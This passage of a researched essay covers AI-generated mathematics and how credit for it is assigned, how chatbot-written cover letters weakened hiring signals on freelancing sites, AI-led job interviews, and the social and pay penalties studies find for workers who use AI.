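On 21 September OpenAI announced that the same model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The company had approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board, but they instead set up an independent, unpaid group of nine, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its members include Gowers and Martin Hairer, who had signed the medallists' declaration. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) stressed that the members had signed nothing limiting what they say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements.

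The group asked mathematicians for their views, received over 600 replies, and published its advice on 29 September. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. The rest is for companies that carry on regardless. If a mathematician fully understands a proof, that person should publish it in the usual way and give talks about it. If nobody understands it yet, the company takes on a set of duties:

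- It should search the literature and cite whoever first introduced each idea, even if the model found the idea independently.
- It should put the results in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls.
- It should publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost.
- It should explain how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve.
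- It should help to pay for the work of understanding the proofs, without directing that work.

Under the rule on citations, the earlier author is cited whether a model copied an argument or worked it out again, so nobody has to settle that question, which Miller's case raised. The other duties let a company be responsible for a proof without anyone having to pretend that a person wrote it.

A week later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results, almost all of which came from a single agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) says the company drew on AGMAI's advice. OpenAI did follow some of it, publishing ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of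 the computing used, figures on how many problems it had attempted, and Lean versions of many proofs. But it put everything in its own repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and promised better citations only for future releases.

The Association for Human Mathematics, which mathematicians had founded the month before, protested that OpenAI had ignored AGMAI's first request. AHM (2026) called the release of over 700 files at once a demonstration of power rather than scholarship. Some of the papers later needed correction or withdrawal, according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026). Others were extraordinary, and Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said of one proof that a human who had done it would instantly have earned a Fields Medal. Nobody has a good claim to a medal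 for that proof, because typing one prompt is hardly what the prize is meant to reward.

### What a proof checker leaves open

OpenAI handled another major result differently, sending it to outside experts before making it public. The proof concerned quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force, and showed that the theory exists in a precise mathematical sense. A committee of five, chaired by the physicist David Gross, held back the material while it checked whether the proof was correct and its citations fair. On 25 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that the proof had passed their tests but did not properly credit the earlier work on which it rests. OpenAI had promised seven weeks earlier to improve its citations.

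The committee also found that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish what the company had announced. Lean can't catch this kind of mistake, because it checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement matches the announcement. If someone announced a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the file proved only that every such number is the sum of two whole numbers, Lean would still accept the proof. The committee had to write stronger tests of its own, and the submission passed them.

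Lean also cannot show where an idea came from, because a step is just as valid with or without a citation. Somebody who knows the literature has to check that. The committee's review introduces a new practice of checking for fair attribution as well as correctness. The committee plans to do the same for every proof it receives, with help from other experts.

Checking takes time, however, and many people objected to the committee holding back the proof while it checked. The committee still thinks a short, fixed delay is valuable, but decided that physicists as a whole should set the policy. Until they do, it will immediately release whatever it receives and mark it as unassessed. Readers may then see a proof some time before they learn whose work it builds on.

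### Whether to share a promising direction

Tao has warned that researchers may stop sharing promising directions. This would damage the arrangement in which scientists share their results in return for credit. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa published their approach years before anyone used it to solve the prize problem, which allowed Buckmaster and Alpöge to build on it. In the past, a mathematician who shared an approach this early could expect rivals to need months or years to catch up, but OpenAI's agents needed less than four days.

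A rough calculation shows when a researcher gains more credit by keeping an idea secret. Suppose publishing a promising idea earns 20 units of credit, and being first to the full solution earns 100. If publishing lowers the researcher's chance of finishing first from 60% to 50%, the researcher loses 10 units on average but gains 20, and so should publish. If AI companies can quickly build on the idea and publishing lowers the chance to 20%, the average loss is 40 units, and the researcher does better to keep the idea secret.

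The result changes again if companies attack famous problems without waiting for a hint, as OpenAI has done, because secrecy then protects the author less. If the author has only a 30% chance of finishing first even if they keep quiet, publishing again leaves them 10 units worse off, but it at least secures the 20 for the idea. Buckmaster and Alpöge had kept their work private, but a garbled rumour about it still started a race. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, observed that they ended up releasing their papers in a hurry. Structural biologists who fear a rival similarly cut corners.

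There is little evidence yet on whether mathematicians are sharing less. Juhász says he always thinks twice before discussing unfinished work, but he presents this as an old habit. Thom's and Buckmaster's complaints point to a newer worry, that a mathematician who tries out an idea in a chatbot is revealing it to a company that may be working on the same problem. Clear limits on what AI companies may do with such conversations would help.

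Proper citation would strengthen the case for publishing by protecting the 20 units an author gets for the idea itself, though it wouldn't slow the agents down. If later proofs use the idea without citing its source, those units shrink towards zero, and secrecy becomes the better choice even when it offers only a small advantage in the race.

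## Which signs of competence survive when anyone can produce good writing?

Most job applicants have no famous achievement to point to, so they have to convince an employer who can't directly see how good they are. A careful application letter used to signal ability because less capable applicants found it harder to write one. A chatbot can now write such a letter for anyone in seconds, so employers have begun to look for other evidence.

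### Spence's two kinds of worker

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when a signal can separate able people from others. In the main example, an employer can't tell less able workers, who produce 1, from more able workers, who produce 2. Each worker can acquire an amount y of a signal. Spence used education, which in this example doesn't make anyone more productive, but the signal could equally be the care that goes into a letter. Its cost, counting time and effort as well as money, is y for a less able worker and y/2 for a more able one.

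Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone whose signal reaches a required level and 1 to everyone else. If the level is 1.5, a less able worker who reached it would keep only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so he accepts the wage of 1 instead. A more able worker would keep 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so she makes the effort. The employer then finds that everyone who reached the level does produce 2. Any level between 1 and 2 works, because less able workers would also reach a level below 1 and nobody would try to reach one above 2.

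AI can change these costs in several ways:

| Cost to the less able | Cost to the more able | Required levels that separate them |
|---|---|---|
| y | y/2 | Between 1 and 2 |
| y/10 | y/20 | Between 10 and 20 |
| y | y | None |
| 0 | 0 | None |

If writing becomes ten times easier for everybody, the employer can ask for ten times as much. Reaching a level of 15 then takes each kind of worker as much effort as reaching 1.5 did before. But if the signal takes both kinds the same effort, any level that the more able are willing to reach will attract the less able too. The employer then has to pay everyone the average wage, which is 1.5 if half the workers are more able. So the signal works only if it takes the less able proportionally more effort, however easy writing becomes.

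Employers can raise the standard only so far, though, because a letter of application can only be so good. Spence noted that a signal can fail because nobody can acquire a suitable amount of it, for example if education came only in lumps of 1 and 3 units. If the best possible letter rated 5 on this scale, no employer could demand 15, and the signal would fail once writing became easy, even though able writers still had an advantage.

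A useless requirement can also survive. Suppose half the workers are more able, each unit of the signal costs every worker 1, and the employer assumes anyone with less than 0.4 units is less able. Everyone then spends 0.4 to earn the average wage of 1.5 instead of the less able workers' wage of 1, and the employer learns nothing about who is more able. Employers may therefore keep asking for cover letters long after they have stopped learning anything from them.

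### What employers read into a two-minute proposal

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this kind of signalling on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, and the 2.7 million applications for them, from January 2021 to July 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT midway through this period, and in April 2023 the website added its own tool for writing a proposal with a click.

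Galdin and Silbert had an AI model grade how well workers had tailored their proposals, using nine questions. Five were about the particular job, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood the goal. The other four were about general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. The job-specific questions counted double, and a near-copy of another proposal by the same worker scored zero on them. In a small check, the model's grades were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' grades were to each other. The researchers measured effort by the time between a worker's first click on a job and the application, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

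Before ChatGPT, employers seem to have used the proposal to judge how much trouble a worker would take, even though writing one took little effort. A proposal one standard deviation better tailored than another improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Proposals that took longer to write were better tailored, including among those by the same worker. Workers who had spent longer were also more likely, once hired, to finish the job with a five-star rating.

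Proposals written with the website's tool scored 11.9 out of 18 for tailoring on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. By the spring of 2024, one standard deviation of tailoring was worth only about $15, and it no longer predicted a five-star result. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer scored slightly lower. The time a worker spent on a proposal still predicted good work almost as well as before, but employers had lost a way of recognising conscientious workers.

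### A simulated market in which letters say nothing

Galdin and Silbert built a mathematical model of the market and fitted it to data from before ChatGPT, because a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of losing the signal from AI's other effects on coding work. In the model, workers differ in ability and in the lowest price at which they would do the job. Each worker chooses what price to ask and how much effort to put into the proposal, and more able workers find the effort easier, as in Spence's example. Employers see the price, the proposal and traits such as reputation and country, and hire whoever seems the best value.

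By these estimates, employers valued a worker at the 80th percentile of ability $97 more than one at the 20th. The traits employers could see explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. How well workers tailored their proposals was a much better guide, with a correlation of 0.55 with ability.

The researchers then simulated the same market with written proposals that took no effort to produce and gave no information about ability. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to need slightly higher pay, so many of them lost out to cheaper workers once employers could no longer recognise their ability. Among the most able fifth, the hiring rate fell most for the most expensive workers, by 24%.

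These results come from a simulation, and no one has observed them in a real market. The simulated employers can't set a test or learn anything from a private conversation. The model also infers ability from the prices and effort that workers chose, so the 3% figure depends on its assumptions about why they made those choices. In the simulation, winning prices dropped by 5% and workers as a group lost about 4% of their gains from the market, while employers came out very slightly ahead because cheaper labour made up for weaker work. Website owners who mainly want to keep employers happy might therefore feel little pressure to restore the signal, although each employer would still like to know which workers are better.

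### How employers reacted to one-click letters

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) examined what real employers did when the website introduced its tool. Their data covered 5.8 million applications for about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, from January to September 2023. Only workers on membership plans costing at least $8.95 a month could use the tool, so the researchers could compare changes in the letters of workers with and without access. Employers couldn't see who had access. The researchers measured tailoring more simply than Galdin and Silbert did, by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job description.

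Using the tool raised a letter's tailoring by about 1.3 standard deviations. Workers who had previously written generic letters gained the most from access, which narrowed the gap between good and bad letter-writers. Access may also have improved a worker's chance of a callback (a private message from the employer), but this result didn't hold up under further checks.

After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The 52% figure compares the whole market before and after the launch, so other changes that spring could explain part of it. Still, the pattern fits Spence's model. The drop came within a month and was larger among employers who had hired on the site before (about 51%) than among those who hadn't (29%). Employers also gave less credit for tailoring in letters written without the tool, which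 took more effort but now looked much like letters written with it.

Employers turned instead to work histories. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews, became 22% stronger. The link between the score and final offers didn't change noticeably, so employers seem to have used reputation mainly to decide whom to talk to.

Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs were filled or completed, or in pay. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, the share of jobs filled also hardly changes, falling from 40.9% to 40.2%. The two results need not conflict, because a market can hire different people while filling as many jobs as before.

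Some evidence suggests that taking care over a letter still helps. Workers submitted more than three-quarters of the tool's letters within a minute of clicking the button. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer on one letter than on another, their chance of winning the job was higher by roughly two-thirds of the average chance. But people may take more trouble over jobs that suit them, so the extra editing may not have caused the success.

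### Who loses when employers rely on track records

A work history remains a good sign of competence despite AI because nobody can produce one at the moment of applying. Spence distinguished signals, which people can choose to acquire, from *indices*, which they can't change, and classed records of a person's past as indices. But people who haven't had the chance to build a work history can't use one to show their competence.

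Before ChatGPT, 71% of the workers in Galdin and Silbert's sample had never been hired on the site when they applied. Other things equal, employers valued a worker with a high reputation about $87 more than one of these newcomers, on jobs worth at most $250. A good proposal let an able newcomer close part of that gap. In the simulated market without that signal, hiring rates change much less across groups that employers can observe than across levels of ability. The main losers are able workers whom employers can no longer tell apart from others with the same record.

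If employers also give more weight to the record itself, as they did when choosing whom to call back, newcomers as a group should lose too. Cui and colleagues raise this possibility but don't measure it. They also point out that people applying to college or for a first job may have nothing comparable to a page of reviews. Beginners would lose further if employers hire fewer of them as AI takes over their usual tasks.

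Newcomers can try to build a track record by working for very little. Galdin and Silbert's model implies that more than a quarter of workers would have paid to get the job they applied for, which the researchers attribute to the value of building a reputation. Someone with savings can afford to work for low pay for longer than an equally skilled person who needs the money now.

### References, degrees and AI skills

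A reference can remain useful even if a chatbot writes it, because its value comes from the person who signs it. Spence observed that people who appear in a market repeatedly can earn a reputation for accuracy, but job seekers appear too rarely to do so. A professor who recommends students every year risks that reputation by praising a weak one. But references favour applicants who already know somebody worth asking. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Brave New World of Hiring* that employers relied on family ties and personal recommendations for much of history. A large return to those methods would again put outsiders at a disadvantage.

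Degrees, Spence's own example of a signal, can work as signals of competence only as long as weaker students find them harder to get. Where universities grade essays written at home, AI may narrow that difference in difficulty, as it did for cover letters. Supervised exams should preserve more of it.

*AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) offers some evidence on how recruiters weigh education against AI skills. Recruiters in the experiment chose between pairs of invented candidates whose CVs differed in details such as age, education and AI skills. Candidates who listed AI skills were more likely to be invited to interview. Listing these skills also made up for some or all of the disadvantage of being older or having less education, most strongly for office assistants. Candidates with a certificate from a university or company were only moderately more likely to be invited than those who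 simply claimed the skill.

That last result is odd from Spence's point of view, because anyone can type the claim with no effort. Recruiters may assume that few people would risk being found out at the interview, or they may not yet have met many false claims. The candidates were invented, so the experiment can't show whether people who list AI skills have them. If listing AI skills keeps leading to interviews, more applicants will list them, and employers will have more reason to ask for a demonstration. It would be much harder to fake using an AI system to solve an unfamiliar problem, and finding its mistakes, while an employer watches.

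### Interviews and tests

In a live interview, the employer is watching, so a weak applicant can't simply have a chatbot answer the questions. This is less certain when the interview takes place on a screen. Recruiting News Network's *AI Has Broken Hiring. Here's How to Fix It* describes a project that questioned 120 recruitment managers about cheating and analysed 6,380 recorded screening interviews. The researchers concluded that early-stage hiring is breaking down, but they did the research to develop a start-up idea, so they may benefit from that conclusion.

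Interviews take employers a lot of time, and many now use AI to conduct or assess them. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for real jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The jobs were entry-level customer service positions in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). Human recruiters then judged every interview, along with a standardised test, and decided whom to hire.

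Applicants who spoke to the AI agent were 12% more likely to get an offer and 18% more likely to start the job. Among those who started, they were also 6% more likely to still be there after 30 days, and the people hired were no less productive. The recruitment firm's own staff hadn't expected this. About 60% of those surveyed had predicted worse interviews, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*

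Jabarian and Henkel attribute the improvement to consistency. Human interviewers differ in what they ask and how closely they follow up, so part of the difference between two applicants comes from who interviewed them. The AI agent covered topics more evenly and drew out more information relevant to the decision. Recruiters still gave the standardised test more weight after an AI interview than after a human one, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews, and recruiters took roughly twice as long to review the notes, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

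The experiment is large and well designed, but *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cautions that it covers one recruitment firm, one country and one type of work. Much of customer service is talking clearly to strangers, which candidates also have to do in an interview, so interviews may be a weaker test of programmers.

Avery and colleagues randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants for technology jobs in the United States to different interview arrangements. About 85% continued with their application when there was no interview, compared with roughly 68% when there was a live online interview and 40% when they had to record answers to set questions with no interviewer present. The figure for live interviews is less certain because only 94 applicants were in that group. Recorded interviews also put off many of the best-qualified applicants, and women slightly more than men.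 In a separate survey experiment, people thought recorded interviews were less fair and expected more candidates to be competing in them.

The researchers then had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the same recorded answers, and looked up the applicants' careers a year later. The AI scores predicted employment and seniority at least twice as well as either the recruiters' scores or measures based on CVs. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and a good or bad first answer affected how they judged the rest. This suggests that interviews contain useful information that human listeners often miss, though an employer can't use it if the strongest applicants have already dropped out.

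The willingness to complete an interview may be informative in itself. *Better Together* (2025) reports that only about a quarter of applicants invited to a 30-to-40-minute AI interview completed it. Those who did may simply have wanted the job more. To remove this effect, one experiment used only applicants who had finished the interview and varied whether recruiters saw a report on it. For someone without a track record, such a report could provide some of the information that a good cover letter used to provide.

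Even an applicant's choice of interviewer can become a signal. When Jabarian and Henkel let applicants choose, about 80% picked the AI agent, and those with lower test scores were more likely to pick it. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model that Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi built from these data. In the model, applicants gain from picking the interviewer that suits them if employers ignore the choice, but weaker applicants end up worse off than under random assignment if employers learn to infer ability from it.

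### Was good writing ever a fair test?

One could argue that employers should never have relied on writing. A brilliant programmer may write poor English, and a polished letter may show only that the applicant went to a good school or had a friend check it. In Spence's example, suppose an able programmer writing in a second language has a signalling cost of y instead of y/2. Reaching a required level of 1.5 would leave them with only 0.5 of the higher wage of 2, so they settle for a wage of 1, and the employer takes them for someone less able. A tool that removed only the language difficulty would cut their cost to y/2 and make the signal more accurate.

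Some evidence supports this view. Cui and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which more job seekers were hired when a tool corrected their writing without generating text for them, and employers were just as satisfied. Galdin and Silbert also found that, before ChatGPT, employers paid for signs that a worker had thought about the job, but paid nothing measurable for the general qualities the study graded, including correct English and a professional tone.

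The complaint about polish is therefore right but doesn't cover everything that employers lost. Grammar correction helps an applicant express a plan they already have. The one-click tool also supplies the plan, so employers can't tell whether the applicant has read the job description. Besides, signalling on this website took only about three-quarters of an hour per job in total, with an average of 29 applicants spending a minute and a half each. That seems reasonable for information that employers valued. A process in which hundreds of people each spent an evening on an application would be harder to defend.

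The replacements can also be unfair. The recorded interviews scored by the AI tool that Avery and colleagues tested discouraged more women from continuing, even though the share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on the tool's shortlists than on the human recruiters'. An unassisted interview in English also brings back much of the second-language programmer's disadvantage. That may be reasonable for a customer service job, where speaking English is part of the work, but not for a job that consists mostly of writing code.

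## How are people judged when AI does part of their work?

AI also makes it harder for employers to judge people after hiring them. AsiaOne's *Performance appraisals* (2026) reported that managers in Singapore writing annual reviews in December 2026 struggled to tell whose thinking was behind the work and how much of it AI had done. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) explained in *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* why this affects a worker's reputation. AI reduces the effort and ability needed to get a good result, so an observer can't be sure whether the result reflects well on the person or only on the tool.

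Suppose half of a firm's workers are able. Working alone, an able worker writes a good report 80% of the time and a less able one 20% of the time. With AI, the figures rise to 95% and 85%. A manager who reads a good report can then work out how likely its author is to be able:

| Who uses AI | Chance that the author of a good report is able |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% |
| Everybody | 53% |
| Half of the able and 90% of the less able (for a report written with AI) | 38% |

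When everybody uses AI, a good report barely changes the manager's estimate of the chance that its author is able, which was 50% before they read it. A bad report still counts against its author, because able workers write only 25% of bad reports, up from 20% before AI. AI users therefore lose most of the credit for good work but still get most of the blame for bad work. Porsdam Mann and colleagues described a similar asymmetry.

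In the last row, the manager also suspects that weaker workers rely on AI more, and so thinks less of the author than if they had never seen the report. If everybody used AI, there would be no reason for this suspicion, but a good report would still be weak evidence of ability.

### Judgments of imagined colleagues

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people. In the first, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either an AI tool or an ordinary software dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected others to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and were less willing to mention the tool.

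The second experiment suggested they were right to worry. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) reports that 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. They rated the AI users as the laziest and least competent, whatever the employee's age, gender or occupation.

The penalty shrank when AI suited the task. In the fourth experiment, 1,006 people assessed candidates for either a manual task, such as writing notes by hand, or a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. For the digital task the penalty disappeared, and AI users seemed slightly better suited to the work. For the manual task, it is reasonable to doubt that an AI enthusiast is the right person. Evaluators who often used AI themselves were also less likely to think other users lazy, and *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, from Duke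 University's Fuqua School of Business, reports that the bias disappeared among them.

Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed 1,026 engineers the same Python code. The only difference was whether the engineers were told that its author had worked alone or with help from AI. They rated the code about equally good in both cases, but rated the author's competence 9% lower on average when they thought AI had helped (6.18 compared with 6.80 on an 11-point scale, a difference of 0.31 standard deviations).

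The penalty was about twice as large for women (0.83 points) as for men (0.41), according to *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025). The penalty came entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. Men in that group took 1.79 points off women who used AI. Acar and colleagues' summary adds that older workers were also penalised more, but the experiment varied only the author's gender. The evidence on age comes from a separate survey of 919 engineers, in which older engineers expected a slightly larger penalty than younger ones.

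The evidence on gender is mixed, as Reif and colleagues found no difference between men and women. The effect of gender may depend on the occupation, or on whether evaluators already doubt women's competence in it. Pringle (2026) reports another case where gender mattered. People judged identical AI-written CVs more harshly under a woman's name.

Fear of the penalty may stop people from using AI. At the engineers' company, 61% of those who expected hardly any penalty used the firm's AI coding assistant, compared with 33% of those who expected a large one. But some of the second group may have disliked the tool for other reasons and cited their managers' opinion as an excuse.

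### Less credit and less pay

In *The AI Penalization Effect*, Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025) ran 11 experiments with 3,846 participants to test whether people would also pay AI users less. In the first, 303 people imagined hiring a graphic designer to make an advertisement in about an hour. They offered $47 on average, but $33 if the designer had asked to use AI. The difference was 1.23 standard deviations, about four times the difference in the engineers' ratings. The gap was almost as large when participants imagined employing the designer for four years ($53 and $40).

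In another experiment, people imagined that their five employees had become slightly more productive. Of those given no reason for the improvement, 79% would have raised the employees' pay, compared with 52% of those told it came from new AI tools. Withholding a raise here is easier to defend than the designer's lower fee, because the employer had provided the tools and could reasonably claim some of the gain.

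Kim and colleagues attributed the pay cuts to lower credit. Participants thought that a designer who used AI deserved less credit for the advertisement, and those who gave less credit tended to pay less. The link was weaker when an employment contract guaranteed a bonus. In that case, the researchers attributed about $17 of the cut to lower credit, compared with $27 when the bonus was only customary. But participants answered the questions about credit after setting the pay, so some may have been justifying a decision they had made for other reasons.

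Another experiment casts doubt on the idea that observers are only working out who did what. Participants offered $49 to a designer who worked alone, $35 to one who had help from AI, and $54 to one who had help from another designer. If they were only judging the first designer's contribution, they should have offered less for either kind of help, because a human helper also makes that contribution harder to identify. Participants may have assumed that two people needed paying. They may also think that money should reward human effort, whoever supplies it.

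### When real money is at stake

Experiments with real consequences deserve more weight than those set in an imagined office, because people often behave differently when the situation is real. Kim and colleagues ran two such experiments with gig workers who had written short social media posts promoting a coffee maker. In the first, 140 people each divided a $1 bonus among four workers, knowing that their decisions would determine real payments. The researchers had randomly labelled two of the workers as AI users. Those two received 35 cents between them, and the other two received 65 cents. In the second, 505 people each saw one post and chose a bonus of up to $5 for its writer. They gave $3.27 on average if they heard nothing about AI and $2.28 if they heard that the worker had used it.

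The participants in these experiments were giving away the researchers' money, but Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, tested whether people would spend their own to penalise AI users. Earlier participants had each earned a £1 bonus by correctly counting small pictures in five grids, some with help from AI. A new group of 491 British people could then spend part of their own 40 pence to destroy a stranger's bonus, with no gain to themselves. Each penny spent destroyed 5 pence. On average, they destroyed 36% of the bonus of people who had used AI on all five grids, and less if the stranger had used it less.

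Some people destroy strangers' money in experiments like this even without a grievance, so the increase with AI use is more informative than the 36% figure. Each participant also judged 13 cases side by side, which drew attention to the differences in AI use. Counting pictures has no value except as proof of effort, so a customer who wanted a broken program fixed might mind AI use much less.

In Reif and colleagues' third experiment, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and earned more if the candidate they chose did well. Managers who didn't use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't either, while managers who used it often preferred candidates who used it daily. If both groups were trying to earn as much as possible, they must have had opposite beliefs about what AI use reveals about a candidate.

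### Ignoring good advice to look competent

Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, studied how workers behave when they know someone will see how much they rely on AI. Almog hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into categories such as dogs, clocks and trucks. Each worker made a first choice, saw the suggestion of an AI system that was right 85% of the time, and could then switch to it. A personnel specialist would then score the workers, and the firm would invite 30% of them back at double the pay.

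Everyone knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate a worker would be at the same AI-assisted task. The specialist saw only accuracy for a third of the workers, but for the rest also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Workers whose switching was visible switched on 26.2% of images, compared with 30.5% for the others, and their accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 79.1%. They also took about two seconds longer over each first choice, but those choices were no more accurate.

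Almog describes when a worker switches from their own answer to the AI's, which has a chance κ of being right. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch whenever their confidence in their own answer is below κ. If they expect a penalty for switching, equivalent to losing λ in accuracy, they switch only when their confidence is below κ − λ. With κ = 0.85 and λ = 0.2, a worker who is 70% sure keeps their own answer, although switching would raise their chance of being right by 15 percentage points.

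The workers' fear seems to have been realistic. Almog later asked some of those who came back to score other workers' records. Workers with higher scores were more likely to become the scorer's partner, and the scorer was paid according to the partner's accuracy. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a worker's score by about one point, while an extra percentage point of reliance on AI lowered it by 0.36. Three more switches therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did.

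Almog also told half of the workers whose switching was visible that the specialist knew about their strong track records. This half relied on AI just as little as the other half. But a written assurance is a poor substitute for years of working together, and the experiment used strangers on a half-hour job. The experiment is still the best evidence that fear for one's reputation can make work worse, because the workers had a real chance of further employment and got more images wrong trying to protect that chance.

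### Is the penalty fading?

If people penalise AI use because they aren't used to it, the penalty should shrink as AI becomes normal. The strongest evidence for this comes from *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), in which 447 engineers at Microsoft reviewed four pieces of code by invented authors. Nearly all of them (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves. A note disclosing AI help lowered their ratings of the author's competence by only 0.03 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The study was large enough to rule out a penalty of the size that Acar and colleagues had found.

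Some reviewers may have missed the note, which was one sentence in a short description of the code. Most of the researchers also worked for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. Even where AI use doesn't hurt anyone's reputation, reviewers can still be unfair for other reasons, such as the author's job title. The same engineers rated identical code lower, and its author less competent, when the author was a junior engineer instead of a very senior one.

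Outside programming, the penalty looks more persistent. In spring 2026 the software company Atlassian asked 961 American office workers to rate an imagined colleague's email summarising a business proposal. They were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for an important project if a note said AI had helped, according to Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*. Colleagues who said they had used AI to support the team and the client did better than those who said it saved them time, but worse than those who didn't mention AI.

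In a companion survey, 94% of such workers said they used AI at work, so common use alone clearly doesn't remove the penalty. Evaluators may assume that someone who mentions AI relied on it more than someone who doesn't. Among workers who said their team celebrated AI use, the impression of laziness almost disappeared and AI users seemed more efficient. But people who like AI may be more likely to describe their team that way, so the culture may not be the cause.

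In *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, Tangermann (2026) describes a much larger effect, from experiments led by Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report without judging its quality. They trusted 68% of employees who hadn't used AI and 24% of those who had, and a gap remained even where the workplace encouraged AI. In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, Schilke and Reimann also found that disclosing AI use lowered trust, across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. Butler and colleagues note that this held even when the AI had only proofread the text, and that the penalty was smaller, but still present, among evaluators who liked technology.

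The kind of task may explain much of the disagreement. *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, from the University of Kent, reports that people object far less to using AI for writing code or organising schedules than for social tasks, where using it suggests that the person doesn't care. Programming is therefore one of the areas where the penalty is most likely to fade, and the result from Microsoft may not apply to a manager's condolence letter. The penalty can also affect how people treat each other. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* found that people give less help to a colleague they see as dependent on AI.

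AI skills have become an advantage in some settings. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* found that recruiters preferred candidates with AI skills by 8 to 15 percentage points, and that the preference was strongest among recruiters who often used AI themselves. However, a candidate who lists AI skills is claiming an ability, while someone who admits that AI did part of a particular job gives up some of the credit for it.

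Some employers now require workers to use AI. The cybersecurity company Mimecast grades employees on their AI use, but not on the time it saves them (Stoller, 2026, *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*). This pressure gives workers a reason to exaggerate. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that employees overstate how much AI has helped them, and *Faking it* (McEachran, 2026) reports that some inflate their AI skills because they fear losing their jobs. A manager may therefore have some employees who hide their AI use and others who make it up, and can't rely on what they say about how they did the work.

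All these experiments compare different people or workplaces, and none followed the same workplace as AI became normal there. They suggest the penalty is weak or absent among programmers who use AI every day, but substantial in much other office work.

### Why esteem can't become abundant

Even if the penalty for using AI vanished, AI could not raise everyone's status. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch argued that growth can supply more of most goods but not of positional ones such as status. A spectator can see better by standing on tiptoe, but not if the whole crowd does the same.

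Suppose a company ranks 100 programmers by the quality of their code. If AI makes everybody's code twice as good, customers get better programs, but the average rank stays at 50.5. If AI helps weaker programmers the most, someone may climb from 90th place to 40th, but only because others have fallen. By contrast, all 100 can use the same new technique at once.

Inventing new rankings makes the competition for esteem less harsh, because more people can come first at something. A mediocre programmer may be the best goalkeeper in the office. But some competition remains, because each ranking has only one top place and people can pay attention to only so many rankings.

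If AI makes a skill common, admiration should move to something that still separates people. Almog's freelancers behaved roughly as this predicts. At the end of the job, they chose which quality their public feedback would emphasise. Among those whose feedback wasn't going to mention AI, 12% chose confidence in their own judgment, and most chose effort. Among those who believed it would also show how much they had relied on AI, 26% chose confidence in their judgment, though effort was still the most popular choice. The shift was limited, and Almog had prompted this group by reminding them that heavy AI use might worry employers.

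### Do people pay more for human work?

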